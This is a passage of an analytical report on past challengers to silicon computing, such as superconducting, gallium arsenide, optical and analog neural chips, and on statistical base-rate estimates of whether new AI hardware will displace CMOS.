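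Quantum computing fails the first test. Shalf and Leland judge it unsuitable for replacing digital computers in tasks they already do well, and Etiemble expects quantum machines to serve as coprocessors for particular problems. Including it would add a censored case, one whose outcome is not yet known, and would not change the record of closed cases.

The last row of the table, in which CMOS overtook bipolar logic, matters most because it shows a challenger winning. It is not in the main list because the question concerns replacements for CMOS, and because both technologies use silicon transistors. But a challenger that wins becomes the mainstream, and people stop thinking of it as a challenger. A list of challengers to the present incumbent therefore can't contain a past winner, so its zero displacements are partly a result of how the question is framed.

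### Past forecasts of a successor

Specialists have tried several times to predict which technology would follow silicon. In 1975 the IBM physicist Robert Keyes called superconducting Josephson devices the most likely candidate for much larger and faster computers. IBM ended its Josephson programme in 1983. According to Mody, Keyes was stressing by 1992 that only the relay, the vacuum tube and the transistor had ever met the requirements of large computing systems.

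The chip industry's roadmap provides a better test because it contains forecasts for specific dates. The emphasis on possible successors to CMOS began with the 2003 edition, according to Das's *ITRS Assessment and Benchmarking of Emerging Logic Devices*. The first three assessments found no alternative with a high potential to displace CMOS in the 2020s, which has been right so far. The roadmap's governing committee then asked for one or two promising technologies for faster development, and in 2009 the working group chose carbon nanotubes and graphene. Because the committee had asked for the best candidates, the choice did not by itself mean that carbon was likely to succeed.

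Two years later the group did make a forecast. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2011) said three technologies would probably be ready for manufacture in five to ten years (2016 to 2021). Two were memories, and both reached the market. Panasonic was already selling microcontrollers with resistive memory in 2013, and Etiemble notes that Everspin has launched a 1-gigabit magnetic memory. The third, carbon electronics, was the only one meant for logic, and it missed the deadline. In 2023 IRDS still described the purity and placement of nanotubes as unsolved problems.

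The new types of memory did not replace the existing ones either. The ITRS roadmap had called for replacements by 2018 for SRAM, the fast memory on processor chips, and possibly for flash storage. Flash kept improving, which, according to the later IRDS roadmap, left little reason to risk an unproven replacement.

The working group was better at judging changes within CMOS. In 2011, it rated nanowire transistors, in which the gate surrounds a very thin channel, among the highest. Manufacturers now mass-produce closely related designs in silicon. The group gave its lowest ratings to eleven devices, including spin transistors and nanomagnetic logic, none of which has overtaken CMOS.

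Journalists set tighter deadlines. In 2015 *Scientific American* declared that, by the end of the decade, at least one new technology must be able to continue silicon's performance gains. Its candidates included graphene, nanotubes, photonics and memristors. IBM had committed $3 billion to research beyond silicon, but its own head of physical sciences said that the graphene results were "not encouraging" and that researchers had two or three years to solve the main problems with nanotubes. They did not solve them in that time, and Nvidia's new GPU in 2020 was a silicon chip with 54 billion transistors. The article had inferred that a successor would arrive because silicon needed one, but that need does not make any particular device work.

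Forecasters who named no single winner did better. Nikonov and Young expected future chips to remain mostly CMOS, with a few other devices in specialised roles. Shalf and Leland found no option clearly superior and expected new technologies to reach the mainstream by joining CMOS platforms. Feldman (2016), in *Down to the Wire for Moores Law*, reported on a talk by Josh Fryman of Intel, who saw no successor coming and thought that one would need 10 to 15 years of development after its discovery. But a forecast of no successor can easily be right for a long time and then badly wrong. A forecaster who said in 1975 that nothing would replace the bipolar transistor would have correctly ruled out Josephson logic but missed CMOS.

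## What happened to superconducting, gallium arsenide, optical and analog neural computers

Why a challenger failed affects what its failure implies for later ones. A technology that lost only because silicon kept improving might do better once that improvement slows, but a slowdown would not help a technology that nobody could build a large memory from. Superconducting, gallium arsenide, optical and analog neural computers all had working parts that looked much better than silicon's, and enough of their history survives to compare why they failed.

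### The cryotron

Dudley Buck of MIT presented the cryotron, a superconducting switch, in 1955. His device, a niobium wire wound around an inch-long tantalum one, was slow, but he expected smaller versions to be faster. IBM took up the idea quickly, according to *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012). James Crowe designed a superconducting memory cell that worked in 10 nanoseconds, about a hundred times as fast as the magnetic-core memories then coming into use. Richard Garwin predicted that a cubic foot of superconducting memory could hold 300 million bits. By the end of 1956 about 100 people at IBM were working on a superconducting computer. The NSA wanted computers a thousand times faster than existing ones, and from 1958 it put 85% of its Project Lightning money into cryogenic technology.

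Cryotron circuits stayed small. IBM put 135 cryotrons on a 40-bit memory chip, but a design for the Air Force that needed 2,300 never worked because too many of them were faulty. The consultancy Arthur D. Little delivered a complete cryotron memory to the NSA in about 1965, according to the Computer History Museum.

Yield was low, and IBM researchers also found that single cryotrons could take up to a hundred times longer to switch than expected. A cryotron switches when its metal changes from superconducting to normal. That change spreads slowly from a few starting points and absorbs heat, much as melting ice does. IBM gave up on fast logic and tried to make cheap memory instead. It ended that work in early 1965, when magnetic memory looked like better value.

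Accounts differ on why cryotrons failed. Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*, quotes a General Electric researcher who saw no future for them after realising that silicon integrated circuits would work in large arrays at room temperature. *Computer Applications of Josephson Junctions* attributes the failure to the cryotron's slow change of state, a premature attempt at large-scale integration and the lack of a theory of superconductivity. The missing theory is the weakest explanation, because John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published one in 1957, eight years before IBM stopped working on cryotrons. A researcher named Juri Matisoo later found some of IBM's equipment for depositing thin metal films in storage and used it to make the next superconducting switch.

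### IBM's Josephson computer

In 1962 Brian Josephson, a doctoral student at Cambridge, predicted that pairs of electrons could cross a thin insulating barrier between two superconductors without resistance. Above a critical current, a voltage of a few millivolts appears across the barrier. A magnetic field lowers the critical current, so a current in a nearby wire can switch the junction from zero voltage to a measurable one. The metal on either side stays superconducting, which makes the switch much faster than a cryotron. In 1966 Matisoo reported measuring a junction that switched in less than a nanosecond.

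IBM's main argument for Josephson circuits was that they would give off far less heat than silicon. Signals take time to travel, so a very fast computer has to be compact, but compact circuits are hard to cool. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) reports a 1980 calculation by Wilhelm Anacker, who then led the programme, for a mainframe running 250 million instructions a second. With the best silicon circuits of the time, the mainframe would have given off about 20 kilowatts, too much to remove from such densely packed circuits. With Josephson circuits, it would have given off less than 10 watts. IBM's researchers expected their machine to be at least ten times as fast as a silicon one and thought a hundredfold gain was conceivable.

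From late 1972 the NSA paid about a quarter of the costs of IBM's programme, hoping for a machine fast enough to break Soviet codes. The programme peaked in the early 1980s at about 125 people and $20 million a year. AT&T and Sperry each ran a project about a tenth as large in case IBM succeeded. Mody estimates the total cost at roughly a quarter of a billion dollars in 2016 money, while De Liso and colleagues quote $300 million. If their figure is in the dollars of the time, it equals 15 years of spending at the peak rate. Mody's lower estimate is more plausible because the programme was much smaller for most of its life.

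IBM never built the whole computer. Its most advanced demonstration linked three chips along a critical signal path of a planned prototype, with about ten levels of logic, and ran at 270 megahertz (a 3.7-nanosecond cycle) in liquid helium. IBM had no working cache, the small, fast memory that a processor uses constantly, so the engineers substituted a transmission line that delayed the signal by a nanosecond. In other tests, gates switched in as little as 13 picoseconds, a speed Gallagher and colleagues compare with that of 90-nanometre CMOS, which came more than twenty years later. *Josephson junctions, superconducting circuits, and qubit for quantum technologies* (2024) credits IBM with a prototype processor running at 1 gigahertz, but the detailed history by Gallagher and colleagues, who all worked at IBM, mentions no such machine.

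In 1980 IBM asked the physicist Emerson Pugh to find out whether Josephson logic could beat silicon. Pugh's committee compared it with the bipolar silicon in IBM's mainframes and tried to predict 15 years of progress. The committee estimated that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast as a bipolar chip that used the same power. It also noted that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits without the severe overheating that had been expected to make a replacement necessary. Robert Gunther-Mohr, another IBM physicist, wrote that he believed the advantage was at most threefold, too little to justify the programme without major changes.

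A task force met at the end of 1980, and 12 of its 15 members voted to cancel the programme. Joseph Logue, one of the three who disagreed, argued that its managers had run it too badly for anyone to tell whether the technology was at fault. He persuaded the head of research, Ralph Gomory, to keep it going, and then took charge of it for a two-year trial period.

Logue's team concentrated on manufacturing. A new development line in East Fishkill, New York, met most of its targets by mid-1983, holding the critical currents of junctions on suitable chips to within 10 to 15% of their average. But teams in New York and Zurich never found a robust design for the cache chip, which IBM had wanted to hold 4 kilobits and deliver data in a nanosecond. Pugh then carried out a second study and concluded that the technology was less certain to work and less competitive with silicon than it had seemed in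 1980. IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983.

Part of the trouble came from the way the gates reset. A gate in IBM's design that had switched to its voltage state stayed there until the power supply reversed direction at the end of the cycle. If the supply reversed too quickly, the gate could go straight into the opposite voltage state without resetting, an error called *punchthrough*. Gallagher and colleagues compare the gate to a ball rolling down a tilted washboard. When the tilt reverses, the ball usually settles in a groove, but occasionally it pauses on a ridge and then rolls off the other way. Researchers at Bell Labs had predicted that punchthrough would disappear below a certain speed, but later work showed that it only becomes exponentially rarer as the reversal slows. A large machine might have been able to use a 2-nanosecond cycle but probably not a 1-nanosecond one.

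Even at 4 degrees above absolute zero, random thermal motion could trip a junction whose critical current was too small. The practical minimum was about 100 microamperes, so engineers could not reduce currents in proportion as they made the circuits smaller, and the heat per unit area would rise.

The physics of superconductors limited how small memory cells could be. IBM's cells stored a bit as a current circulating in a loop, which held a single quantum of magnetic flux. The flux equals the loop's inductance times its current, and the quantum is fixed at about 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds. At 100 microamperes, a loop needs an inductance of about 21 picohenries. Inductance depends on the loop's dimensions, so the cell cannot keep shrinking as a transistor does. Fast superconducting memory was still a problem in 2012, according to Gallagher and colleagues.

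Silicon improved faster than IBM had expected when the programme began. By 1983 IBM expected Josephson technology to be about three times as fast as bipolar silicon at launch, and expected that lead to shrink afterwards. Sales in a growing market also paid for silicon's development. De Liso and colleagues point out that nobody in the 1960s could have predicted that a transistor would cost 0.4 cents by the mid-1970s. That low price undercut the hope that cheap junctions would offset the cost of refrigeration. Bipolar silicon later reached a heat limit, and Carl Anderson, a veteran of the Josephson programme, helped lead IBM's change to CMOS.

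The junctions are still used in other products. They are the main component of D-Wave's quantum computers and of SQUIDs, which are extremely sensitive magnetic sensors used in medicine and submarine detection. The programme also produced about 90 patents and contributed indirectly to two Nobel Prizes won by IBM researchers.

### Japan's programme and single-flux-quantum logic

Japan's government funded a Josephson programme from 1981 to 1989. Its Electrotechnical Laboratory spent nearly $135 million, according to De Liso and colleagues, while Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC contributed matching funds. Japanese engineers built processors, which IBM had not done. They used niobium instead of the lead alloys in IBM's earlier chips, which made the circuits much more reliable. *Digital logic circuits* (1989) reports a microprocessor running at 770 megahertz, and Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-bit one at 1.1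 gigahertz in 1988. The laboratory's ETL-JC1 was the first Josephson computer to run a program stored in its own memory, according to *A multichip superconducting microcomputer ETL-JC1*. Its working memory held only 1 kilobit, or 128 characters of text, when a single silicon memory chip could hold a million bits or more. Japan concluded, as IBM had, that silicon was improving too fast for superconducting computers to catch up.

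Single-flux-quantum logic needs no reset in each cycle, so it avoids punchthrough. It was also very fast in small circuits. By 1993 researchers had built a counter that ran at 100 gigahertz (Lindsay, 1993, *The Limits of Chip Technology*). But a counter needs few junctions, and larger circuits were slow to appear.

Tolpygo (2016), in *Superconductor Digital Electronics*, surveyed 25 years of working superconducting circuits and found that the number of junctions had doubled every 4.5 years, while the number of transistors on a CMOS chip had doubled every 18 months. By 2016 the largest single-flux-quantum circuits had about 100,000 junctions, and ordinary CMOS chips had more than 10 billion transistors. An earlier study had predicted circuits of a million junctions by 2005 and a superconducting supercomputer by 2011, but neither appeared.

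In 2014 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a programme to build a prototype superconducting computer with a clock speed of 10 gigahertz. Tolpygo calculates that the programme's goals required the number of junctions to double every year. Even at that pace, superconducting chips would have needed more than 16.5 years to match the complexity that CMOS chips had already reached by 2016. At the historical pace of one doubling every 4.5 years, they would have needed about 75 years.

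### Gallium arsenide logic

Electrons move through gallium arsenide more easily than through silicon, so a transistor of the same size can switch faster. In laboratory tests that Lindsay reports, gallium arsenide inverters took 10 picoseconds to switch and CMOS inverters took about 50. But Lindsay lists ten ways of measuring a circuit's speed, and warns that a gate with nothing connected to its output can seem five or ten times as fast as one driving other gates. The makers of a new Japanese supercomputer claimed 70 picoseconds for its gallium arsenide circuits, seven times the laboratory figure.

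The most ambitious gallium arsenide computer was the Cray-3. Seymour Cray, who had designed the leading supercomputers of the 1970s, wanted it to be ten times as fast as his Cray-2. Other designers were starting to combine many slower processors. According to the Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*, Cray refused to do this and instead packed more than a thousand gallium arsenide chips into each small module. The machine ran at 474 megahertz, which was fast for the time, but the museum's *Cray-3 CPU section* describes it as difficult to manufacture. Cray had to invest in the company that made the chips.

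Cray Computer Corporation built four prototypes of the Cray-3, according to *CCC Cray-3* from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). One of them, with four processors, went on loan to NCAR in October 1993. It ran simulations of the atmosphere and oceans and drew 90 kilowatts.

By then the company had lost its first customer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which cancelled a $30 million order in December 1991 because the company had missed a deadline for intermediate tests. The laboratory chose a C-90 from Cray's former company for about the same price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*. The C-90 used silicon. Cray Computer eventually got its machine working but found no buyers. When it filed for bankruptcy in March 1995, it had a working prototype of its next model, the Cray-4. The Los Angeles Times (1995) cited technical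 and financial problems, made worse by a fall in government funding for supercomputers after the Cold War. NCAR shut down its Cray-3 the day after the filing.

Silicon designers, meanwhile, were putting whole processors on a chip. Fowler describes a CMOS chip from 1997 that IBM designed to run at 350 megahertz. It measured 18 millimetres on a side and held two mainframe processors. The Cray-3 was built for different work and had a clock about a third faster, but a manufacturer could make and test the IBM chip as a single part.

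Much of this difference came from silicon's oxide. Silicon reacts with oxygen to form a stable layer of glass that insulates the transistor and protects its surface. Manufacturers can also etch patterns in the glass and use it as a mask for the next step. Gallium arsenide has no comparable oxide, and Fowler adds that its processing is harder to repeat exactly, so large circuits are difficult to make well. Electrons move quickly in gallium arsenide, but the positive charges that carry current in a p-channel transistor do not. CMOS gates need both n-channel and p-channel transistors, so designers mostly used other circuits, which drew power even when idle.

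Commercial gallium arsenide chip makers found better markets outside computing. Vitesse supplied logic chips for Convex's supercomputers and later moved into communications chips. TriQuint became a major supplier of radio components for mobile phones. Fowler noted in 1997 that gallium arsenide made the fastest solid-state amplifiers, and that it and related compounds dominated semiconductor lasers because they emit light far more efficiently than silicon. These parts need few transistors, so the difficulty of making large circuits matters much less.

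### Optical logic

Light beams can cross without disturbing one another, and a lens can carry thousands of them at once without wires. Light's range of usable frequencies is also about 100,000 times wider than that of electronic signals, some 500 terahertz against 5 gigahertz, according to McMahon (2023) in *The physics of optical computing*. In principle, an optical computer can use that range to work on many signals in parallel or to switch very quickly. According to Lindsay, single optical devices had passed 1,000 gigahertz by 1993.

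The best-known attempt to turn such devices into a digital computer took place at AT&T Bell Labs. In the 1980s, David Miller and colleagues developed the SEED (self-electro-optic effect device), which contains very thin layers of semiconductor that absorb more or less light depending on the voltage across them. The absorbed light produces a current that changes the voltage, which in turn changes the absorption. This feedback lets the device settle into one of two states, so one light beam can control whether another gets through. In 1990, a group under Alan Huang linked arrays of SEEDs with lasers and lenses to make a small digital processor. It ran at about a million cycles a second. A typical high-end personal computer of 1989 ran at up to 20 million, according to The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*.

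Keyes and Landauer, both at IBM, had doubted for years that optical logic would work. They judged new devices by what a large computer needs, such as gain and tolerance of small differences between components. Keyes drew on IBM's Josephson programme in a 1985 article in *Optica Acta*. He recalled that the expected speed advantage had shrunk as silicon improved, and argued that such limits "must be discovered by expensive experience".

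Miller later set out the requirements for an optical transistor in *Are Optical Transistors the Logical Next Step?* (2010). The output of one gate must be in the right form to drive the next, and strong enough to drive at least two. Each gate must clean up the signal it receives, and light reflected from its output must not act as an input. The gate should not need delicate adjustment to stay at its operating point. A 1 must still be read as a 1 if some light is lost on the way, which is a problem for any design that represents a 1 by brightness alone. Few optical proposals met all these conditions, whereas ordinary transistors routinely do. Miller's criticism is more credible because he had helped invent the leading optical device.

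Size was another obstacle. Lindsay thought optical devices would probably never become as small as silicon transistors, and they still have not. McMahon gives about a million components per square centimetre for optical chips and 10 billion transistors for electronic ones. The gap in useful work is smaller, because an electronic processor can switch only a few percent of its transistors in each cycle without overheating.

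McMahon attributes the end of the optical neural network research of the 1980s mainly to the rapid growth of silicon's transistor counts and clock speeds, along with a loss of interest in neural networks in the 1990s. Silicon's progress explains less about the fate of optical logic, which still lacked a competitive transistor decades later. Companies have sold optical correlators, special-purpose machines that compare patterns, several times over the past few decades. Optical components did much better in communications, where modulators related to the SEED encode data onto light for optical fibres.

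### Analog neural chips

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology wanted to make silicon circuits work more like nerve cells. A transistor still passes a tiny current when its control voltage is below the level that turns it fully on, and that current grows exponentially with the voltage. Mead used this behaviour for calculations that would take many transistors in a digital circuit. In the 1980s he and his students built chips modelled on the retina and the inner ear. He argued in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) that large adaptive analog systems would tolerate faulty components better than digital ones and use far less power.

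Mead also influenced Intel. On a recruiting trip to Mead's university in the winter of 1987–88, the Intel engineer Bruce McCormick talked with him about neural networks and returned with ideas for building one from Intel's memory technology, as a colleague recalled to the Computer History Museum. In 1989 Intel announced the 80170, or ETANN ("electrically trainable analog neural network"), which had 64 analog neurons and 10,240 synapses. Each synapse stored its weight as electric charge on an insulated part of a transistor, as flash memory does, so the weight remained when the power was off. According to WikiChip, the chip had an area of 93 square millimetres, and Intel's own board could link up to eight chips. Users trained the network with a separate system attached to a personal computer.

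A Bell Labs chip described in *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) was faster than ETANN. It had 256 neurons, each with 128 connections that could hold only two values. It processed more than 100 billion connections a second on less than 0.8 watts, or at most 8 picojoules per connection. That was remarkable for the time, but digital CMOS later became far more efficient. By McMahon's figures, an Nvidia H100 uses no more than 0.25 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication, about a thirtieth as much for a much more precise operation.

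Digital chips were already competing with ETANN inside Intel. *A 40,000 Pattern/sec Recognition Accelerator with Learning Capability* (Park, Buckmann and colleagues, 1993) describes a digital pattern-recognition chip from Intel and a company called Nestor. The chip calculated how closely an input matched stored patterns, and it included a floating-point unit and a microcontroller for learning. Mark Holler, one of ETANN's main designers, co-wrote the paper, so at least some of the people who knew the analog chip best had moved to digital arithmetic within four years.

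ETANN was hardly used. Neural networks were then too small and poorly understood to be of much practical value, although a military project did try to build a missile seeker around the chip. The columnist John C. Dvorak wrote, "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." The hardware had weaknesses too. In *High-Performance Mixed-Signal Neurocomputing With Nanoscale Floating-Gate Memory Cell Arrays*, Merrikh-Bayat, Guo and colleagues (2018) blame the poor results of earlier chips of this type on crude, bulky memory cells. They used much better cells in a small network for images of 28 by 28 pixels. The idea of storing weights as charge survived as one form of analog in-memory computing, and Mead's ideas grew into neuromorphic engineering.

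### Why the machines failed

The last column of the table gives a judgement of what would have happened to each project if silicon had stopped improving soon after the project began. This is a rough way to separate the causes.

| Technology | Main defects of its own | Likely outcome if silicon had stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Cryotrons | Slow switching, low yield | Failure as logic, perhaps some use as memory |
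| IBM's Josephson logic | No fast cache, gates that failed to reset | A few very fast machines, if someone had solved the memory problem |
| Gallium arsenide logic | Small circuits, difficult manufacturing | A larger share of supercomputers |
| Optical logic | No compact gate that could reliably drive others | Failure |
| Analog neural chips | Bulky memory cells, limited precision | A small niche, for lack of applications |

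Gallium arsenide is the clearest case of a technology losing to silicon. Its gates worked, companies sold computers built from them, and Cray's machine ran real scientific programs. Silicon remained an option for customers partly because gallium arsenide was so hard to manufacture. In optical logic, the basic gate was inadequate regardless of how silicon progressed. Analog neural chips faced a different problem, as few people in 1989 needed neural network hardware of any kind.

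A challenger's defects take years to fix, and silicon improves in the meantime. By Fowler's figures, the smallest features on a chip had halved in size about every five years since 1970. A transistor's speed is roughly inversely proportional to its length, so speed doubled about every five years. At that rate, a threefold lead disappears in about eight years. IBM worked on Josephson devices from 1964 to 1983, long enough at the same rate for silicon transistors to become about 14 times as fast, which would have erased a tenfold advantage over the silicon of 1964. De Liso and colleagues also raise the possibility that IBM's announcements pushed silicon companies to work harder, though they offer no direct evidence.

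The veterans of IBM's programme whom Mody interviewed all accept that cancelling it was right, but they disagree on why. Some blame the memory, some punchthrough, and others silicon's unexpectedly long run of progress. Logue blamed the managers and said that many of the team's 50 PhDs cared more about publishing than about producing a computer. Most of the interviewees reject that description, although they admit that basic choices, such as whether to use lead or niobium, stayed open for a long time. Better management might have saved a few years, but the size of the flux quantum is fixed, and Japan's programme, with different managers and better materials, did not produce a competitive memory either.

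De Liso and colleagues are more sympathetic to the technology, calling it a "false-failed innovation" and suggesting that IBM committed to it about 35 years too early. The later record gives little support to this view. Thirty-three years after IBM stopped, Tolpygo found that superconducting circuits had a hundred-thousandth as many switches as ordinary CMOS chips. Other researchers attributed the gap to too little money, immature manufacturing and poor design software. Tolpygo doubts these explanations, because each has an obvious remedy, and looks instead at physical limits such as the space that inductors and resistors take up. But money and physics are hard to separate here, because silicon's sales paid for decades of manufacturing improvements, while superconducting logic had no large market to finance the same work.

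The fatal technical problem in IBM's programme was the cache, which the engineers had left out of their most successful demonstration. Some sceptics had correctly predicted that the programme would fail, but for the wrong reason. They had long argued that nobody could make barriers a few atoms thick consistently enough for a computer chip. The East Fishkill line showed that IBM could, and manufacturers now use similarly thin barriers in magnetic memory chips.

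## From the record to a probability

None of the fourteen past challengers displaced mainstream digital logic. That gives a base rate of zero, but the next challenger could still succeed. If every challenger had a 5% chance of displacement, all fourteen would still fail about 49% of the time. With a 10% chance each, that figure falls to 23%, and with a 20% chance, to 4%. The record is compatible with a range of small probabilities, and a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each.

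### Laplace's rule

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance that the next case will succeed, using only the record of past cases. His method starts by assuming that the unknown chance of success, *p*, is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1.

The result follows from placing a marker at random on a line from 0 to 1, at position *p*, and then placing one point at random for each past case. A case counts as a success if its point lands to the left of the marker. With *n* cases, the marker and the points divide the line into *n* + 2 gaps. The point for the next case is equally likely to land in any gap, because all the positions are random. If *s* past cases succeeded, *s* + 1 of the gaps lie to the left of the marker, so the next case succeeds with probability (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For no successes in fourteen cases, that is 1/16,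 or 6.3%.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts that Laplace took 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. Critics ridiculed this because people know far more about the sun than how often it has risen.

The starting assumption is also odd for computer hardware, because it means expecting half of all challengers to win before looking at any of them. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more of the initial weight near 0 and 1. Its estimate is (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1), or 3.3% for the fourteen cases, none of which succeeded. The two methods would give nearly the same estimate with thousands of cases, but with these fourteen the first method's estimate is almost double the Jeffreys estimate.

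Statisticians disagree about which starting assumption to use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour Laplace's among those meant to express ignorance. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that a forecaster with no successes to count should build whatever is known into the starting assumption rather than pretend to be ignorant.

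A third option, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932, gives some initial probability to success never happening. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) shows that if "never" starts with a probability of one half, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2)². For fourteen failures that is 1/256, or 0.4%. Haldane's assumption suits a possible law of nature, but it suits computing hardware badly because transistors did replace vacuum tubes.

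### The upper bound

Another common calculation finds how high the chance of success, *p*, could be before fourteen straight failures would be surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below 5%, solving (1 − *p*)¹⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* = 19%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. The popular shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of cases gives 21%, which is slightly too high because the shortcut is accurate only for larger samples.

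Using an upper bound as an estimate can cause serious errors. Winkler and colleagues describe a case involving the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The probability that she had it was 1.8% if the test's false-positive rate was set at the upper bound, and 100% if it was set at the observed rate of zero. Winkler and colleagues combined expert opinion with the record to get a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which gave a probability of 5.3%, about three times the figure from the supposedly cautious upper bound.

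### Other versions of the list

| Cases counted | Displacements | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 challengers | 0 | 6.3% | 3.3% | 19% |
| 6 closed cases only | 0 | 12.5% | 7.1% | 39% |
| 19, with five forgotten projects added | 0 | 4.8% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 11, with related technologies merged | 0 | 7.7% | 4.2% | 24% |
| 15, with CMOS added as a challenger to bipolar logic | 1 | 11.8% | 9.4% | 28% |

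The estimate depends as much on how we treat the eight censored cases as on the choice of prior. Counting all fourteen cases treats unfinished work, such as graphene transistors, as failure. Leaving the censored cases out is too generous, because everyone would notice if a challenger took over a tenth of the market, whereas a failing one can linger for decades. Carbon nanotube transistors have gone 28 years without a computing product, which is evidence of failure, though weaker than a cancellation. Counting each censored case as half a failure gives a total of ten and an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3%.

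The rule also applies to lower outcome levels. Two of the six closed cases reached a niche (level 1), so the estimate for the next challenger is 3/8, or 38%. With all fourteen cases, it is 3/16, or 19%. By either estimate, a challenger is about three times as likely to reach a niche as to displace CMOS.

### From one challenger to four

Four families of AI hardware are now in development, and a government may care more about whether at least one succeeds than about any particular one. Under Laplace's assumption, Wagenmakers and colleagues give the chance that *n* failures will be followed by *z* more as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *z* + 1). With fourteen past cases and four new ones, the chance that all four fail is 15/19, so the chance of at least one success is 4/19, or 21%. Counting only the closed cases raises this to 4/11, or 36%.

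Multiplying four separate chances of failure, each 15/16, would put the chance of at least one success slightly higher, at 23%. The answers differ because the true success rate is unknown, so if the first of the four failed, that would be a reason to lower the estimate for the other three. Simple multiplication ignores this.

### Counting by time

A forecaster can also count years instead of challengers. Laplace's rule then gives a forecast that depends on the length chosen for each trial, which it should not. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, or 52%.

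Their solution is to treat the events as arriving at an unknown but constant rate, and to let the length of a trial shrink towards zero. After *T* years without an event, the chance of none in the next *t* years is then *T*/(*T* + *t*). Sixty years without a displacement gives a 60/70 chance of none in the next ten, or a 14% chance of at least one. The choice of trial length makes little difference here because the record is much longer than the forecast period. Six ten-year trials would give 12.5%, and sixty one-year trials would give 14.1%.

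The formula gives a probability of 6% by the end of 2030, 13% by 2035 and 19% by 2040, counting from the end of 2026. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Their warning applies most to the 2030 figure, since a new kind of chip usually needs many years of development before anyone can make it in volume.

The sixty-year record also depends on treating all digital silicon as one incumbent. CMOS overtook bipolar logic only in about 1990. Counting from then gives thirty-six years without a successor and a 22% chance of one in the next ten years, about 1.5 times the estimate from the sixty-year record.

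The main results are 6.3%, 21% and 14%, and they do not contradict one another, because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | Question |
|---|---|
| 6.3% | Will one particular challenger, about which the forecaster knows nothing special, displace digital CMOS? |
| 21% | Will at least one of four such challengers do so? |
| 14% | Will any challenger at all, including one that nobody has yet proposed, do so within ten years? |

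The estimates of 6.3% and 21% have no fixed deadline. They cover roughly the time past challengers have had, which in most cases is decades, so neither is a forecast for 2030. It would also be a mistake to multiply the 14% by four because there are four families.

### When failures are related

Zabell explains that Laplace's rule requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a series of outcomes does not depend on their order. Past challengers may not meet this condition. If most of them failed because silicon was improving quickly, and silicon is now improving slowly, the next challenger differs from them in a way that affects its chance of success.

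Related failures also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If every pair among *n* cases has the same correlation *r*, the effective size is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A correlation of only 0.14 reduces fourteen cases to about five. Laplace's rule then gives the next challenger a 1/7, or 14%, chance of success.

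Nobody can measure this correlation from a record in which every outcome is the same, so the effective sample size of five is an illustration. Five is probably low, because the past machines failed for several different reasons, even if some shared the same physics and all faced the same competitor. An effective size between five and fourteen seems reasonable, which puts the estimate for a single challenger between 6% and 14%.

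If the old cases shared a cause of failure, the new ones probably do too, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. If four challengers each had an independent 1/7 chance, the chance of at least one success would be 46%. The formula for a run of new cases gives 40%, because it allows for uncertainty about the success rate but not for a shared cause. If the four were certain to succeed or fail together, the chance would be 14%.

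The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that silicon stalls, that each of the four challengers would then have a 70% chance of success, and that none can succeed otherwise. Each has a 14% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 20%, because all four fail in the 80% of cases where silicon keeps improving. Having several challengers would add little to the chance of a success, and the forecast would depend mostly on the outlook for silicon.

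### How often new technologies win in other markets

A broader class of technologies can supplement a short record. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) studied 36 technologies in seven markets: lighting, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording, data transfer and painkillers. It included every technology that any firm had ever sold in those markets and followed each for about fifty years on average. A technology counted as separate only if it rested on its own scientific principle, so LEDs were counted separately from incandescent bulbs, but a bulb with a better filament was not.

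Of the 36 technologies, 55% overtook the dominant one on the main measure of performance, and 22% also enabled a firm to overtake the market leader. The 45% that didn't overtake on performance didn't produce a new market leader either. The 22% is the closer measure of displacement, because a new technology generally began to outsell the old one at about the time the market leader changed or soon after. Better performance was often not enough to displace the old technology. For example, incandescent bulbs dominated sales for decades after other lamps began to produce more light per watt.

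Lack of time does not seem to explain why so few technologies won. When the study split its sample at 1960, a change of market leader was more common among the later arrivals (28%) than the earlier ones (18%), even though the later ones had had less time to win. However, 18 cases in each half is a small sample.

For challengers to CMOS, 22% is too high a starting point, because the study left out technologies that never reached the market. Only two of the six closed challengers were ever on sale. If a third of challengers reach the market and 22% of those win, about 7% win overall. This calculation is crude, since selling a few gallium arsenide supercomputers is hardly comparable to selling LCD monitors. But it gives a similar answer to Laplace's rule using different evidence.

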